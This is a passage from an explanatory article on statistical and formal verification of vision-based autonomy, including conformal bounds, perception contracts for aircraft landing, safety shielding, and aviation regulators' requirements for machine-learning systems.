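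The promised probability is also an average over all the calibration samples the engineers might have drawn. Hashemi and colleagues therefore calculate how confident one can be that the limit from one particular sample covers enough future cases. By their formula, the robot study's limit, the second-largest of 200 scores, has only about a 60% chance of covering at least 99% of future cases. Using the largest of 299 scores would raise that chance to 95%.

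Neither version covers the worst case. Suppose a sign classifier fails only for tilts in a band 0.01° wide around 1.234°, and engineers test it at 299 random tilts between −3° and 3°. The band is one six-hundredth of the range, so there is a 61% chance that all 299 tests miss it. The statement that the classifier is right for at least 99% of tilts is still true despite the band.

A randomized smoothing certificate covers every pose in the range unless the sampled votes are unrepresentative, whereas a conformal limit can, by design, leave out up to a fraction ε of the poses.

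### Is a high probability enough?

Durand and colleagues call statistical verification incomplete and weaker than formal proof. Hashemi and colleagues argue, in effect, that formal proof is often unavailable. Existing deterministic tools run out of time or memory on the networks they study, which label every pixel of a street scene or medical scan. Their method draws sample outputs, encloses them in a convex shape, and widens the shape by a conformal bound on the remaining error. It handles whole images from the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, but only for pixel perturbations, not camera movement.

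Another advantage of a statistical test is that it can use real photographs, so its result includes the effects of the lens, the weather and everything else that a scene model leaves out. A proof about rendered pictures also needs samples, to show that the renderings are close enough to reality, so its guarantee for a deployed camera is usually probabilistic too.

The weak point is the assumption about how camera poses are sampled. The robot study drew a new random pose for each starting position, but it attributes real camera shifts to loose mounts, calibration errors and heat, which persist. If a knock leaves the camera at a harmful pose, the robot works with that pose all day rather than facing a 1% risk once. An attacker who can choose the pose defeats the guarantee more directly.

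Rare failures also take many tests to rule out. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes a method for measuring how well a guarantee carries over to a new environment. The method divides a system's states into cells and uses recorded runs to estimate a range for each probability of moving from one cell to another. From these ranges, a model checker computes the lowest possible probability that a run is safe. The method then uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely it is that the true transition probabilities there lie within the same ranges.

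The result is a nested statement, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe in at least 95% of runs in the new place. If the new place is foggy, the confidence falls while the 95% stays the same. This is more informative than an unchecked assumption, but low confidence means only that the old analysis no longer applies, not that the system is unsafe. The tests use an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, both far simpler than driving on a road. The data must also include the system's true position, which is harder to obtain outside a simulator.

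I expect the two kinds of evidence to work best together. A proof can cover every pose in a range, including poses that persist or are chosen deliberately, and a sample of real photographs can provide an estimate of how often such photographs stay within the margin.

### From a correct estimate to a safe landing

A correct label or pose is only useful if the machine that receives it acts safely. One approach is to give the controller a set of possible poses instead of a single estimate, so that it can choose an action that is safe for all of them. The pose sets of Ladner and colleagues could serve this purpose. For one runway marking, the average set filled only 0.16% of the six-dimensional pose space, but if all six ranges shrank equally, each would still be about a third of its original width, or roughly 100 metres along the longest axis. The sets are tighter close to the runway, where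 precision matters most.

Speed is also a limit, because each simulated landing picture took two to three seconds on a laptop, and an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers 140 to 210 metres in that time. Ladner and colleagues expect faster code to help. They also list bad weather, tampering with the target, and scenes with several objects as open problems.

A perception contract works in the other direction. It starts from the errors that the controller can tolerate and asks whether the vision system stays within them. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, apply the idea to aircraft landing. Their contract M gives, for each true state of the aircraft, a set of acceptable position estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

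- Conformance: in every allowed environment, the vision system's estimate lies in the set M(x) for the true state x.
- Correctness: the aircraft approaches its planned path whichever estimates in M(x) the controller receives.

If an aircraft is 10 metres to the left of its path and the contract allows errors of up to 2 metres, the controller receives an estimated offset of 8 to 12 metres to the left and always steers right. If the aircraft is only 1 metre to the left, the estimate might place it to the right of the path, and the controller would steer the wrong way. The proof can therefore show only that the aircraft gets within some distance of the path. Li and colleagues set this distance at 3.6 metres, a figure they attribute to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

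The correctness proof uses a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the aircraft is from its path and must keep falling until the aircraft is close enough. The algorithm divides the states into small cells and uses CROWN to bound the function's rate of change in each. If the proof fails, the algorithm narrows the range of lighting or snow and tries again. It outputs a contract and the conditions in which the contract applies.

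The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres and descends at 10 metres per second. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric formula turns them into a position. Li and colleagues found contracts for simulator images with varying light, and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. The allowed conditions form irregular regions, so a pilot could not summarise them as a minimum light level.

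The correctness part of this argument is a proof, but the conformance part is statistical. The algorithm samples states and environments and fits the contract so that a chosen share of the estimates falls inside it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) reports a test of this step with 80,000 samples and a target of 85%. The measured share was 85.9% at first and 89.1% after the algorithm removed the conditions in which the vision system did worst.

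The proof that the aircraft reaches its path assumes that every estimate meets the contract. A descent of 2.3 kilometres takes 230 seconds, so at ten pictures per second and 85% conformance, about 345 of 2,300 estimates could fall outside the contract. The aircraft may well recover from an occasional bad estimate, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The statistical step is also flawed, because it uses a formula meant for a contract fixed in advance, whereas this contract was fitted to the same samples. The effect is probably small with so many samples, and a fresh set of test pictures would settle the question.

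Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, illustrate what can happen when conformance is imperfect. Their system inverts a contract to find the states that could have produced a given estimate, then acts on the most dangerous one. They tested it on 45 simulated driving scenarios, some in rain or fog, in which a car following another had broken a safety rule. The correction prevented the violation in 33 scenarios and lengthened journeys by 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures to contracts that did not contain the true state.

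*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a similar rule to aircraft on taxiways. A conformal method returns a set of possible positions, and a shield permits an action only if it is safe for all of them. The guarantee holds for one observation at a time. If each set has a 99% chance of containing the true position and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 sets in a row all contain it is only 37%.

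### What do aviation regulators ask for?

Regulators approve a system for stated conditions of use, called its operational design domain. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define this domain, show that their data represent it, and provide evidence that the model generalises and stays stable within it. EASA considers formal methods promising for showing stability, but limited so far to checks around individual inputs. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on its first proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

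The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. All the certificates described so far assume a fixed network, so the certifier has to be run again if an update changes the weights.

For large aircraft, long-standing safety guidance also limits catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A vision network does not have to meet this limit by itself, since other sensors and the pilot can catch its errors, but the developer then has to show that they do not fail in the same conditions as the network. Fog, for example, can block the view of both the camera and the pilot.

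A certificate for a range of camera poses can support the claim of stability in such a case, but it does not show that the tested images represent the operational design domain. Published work on vision-based landing offers little evidence on that point. The dataset paper *LARD 2.0* (2026) finds that earlier studies typically rely on private data or a single simulator and rarely describe their intended operating conditions in detail.
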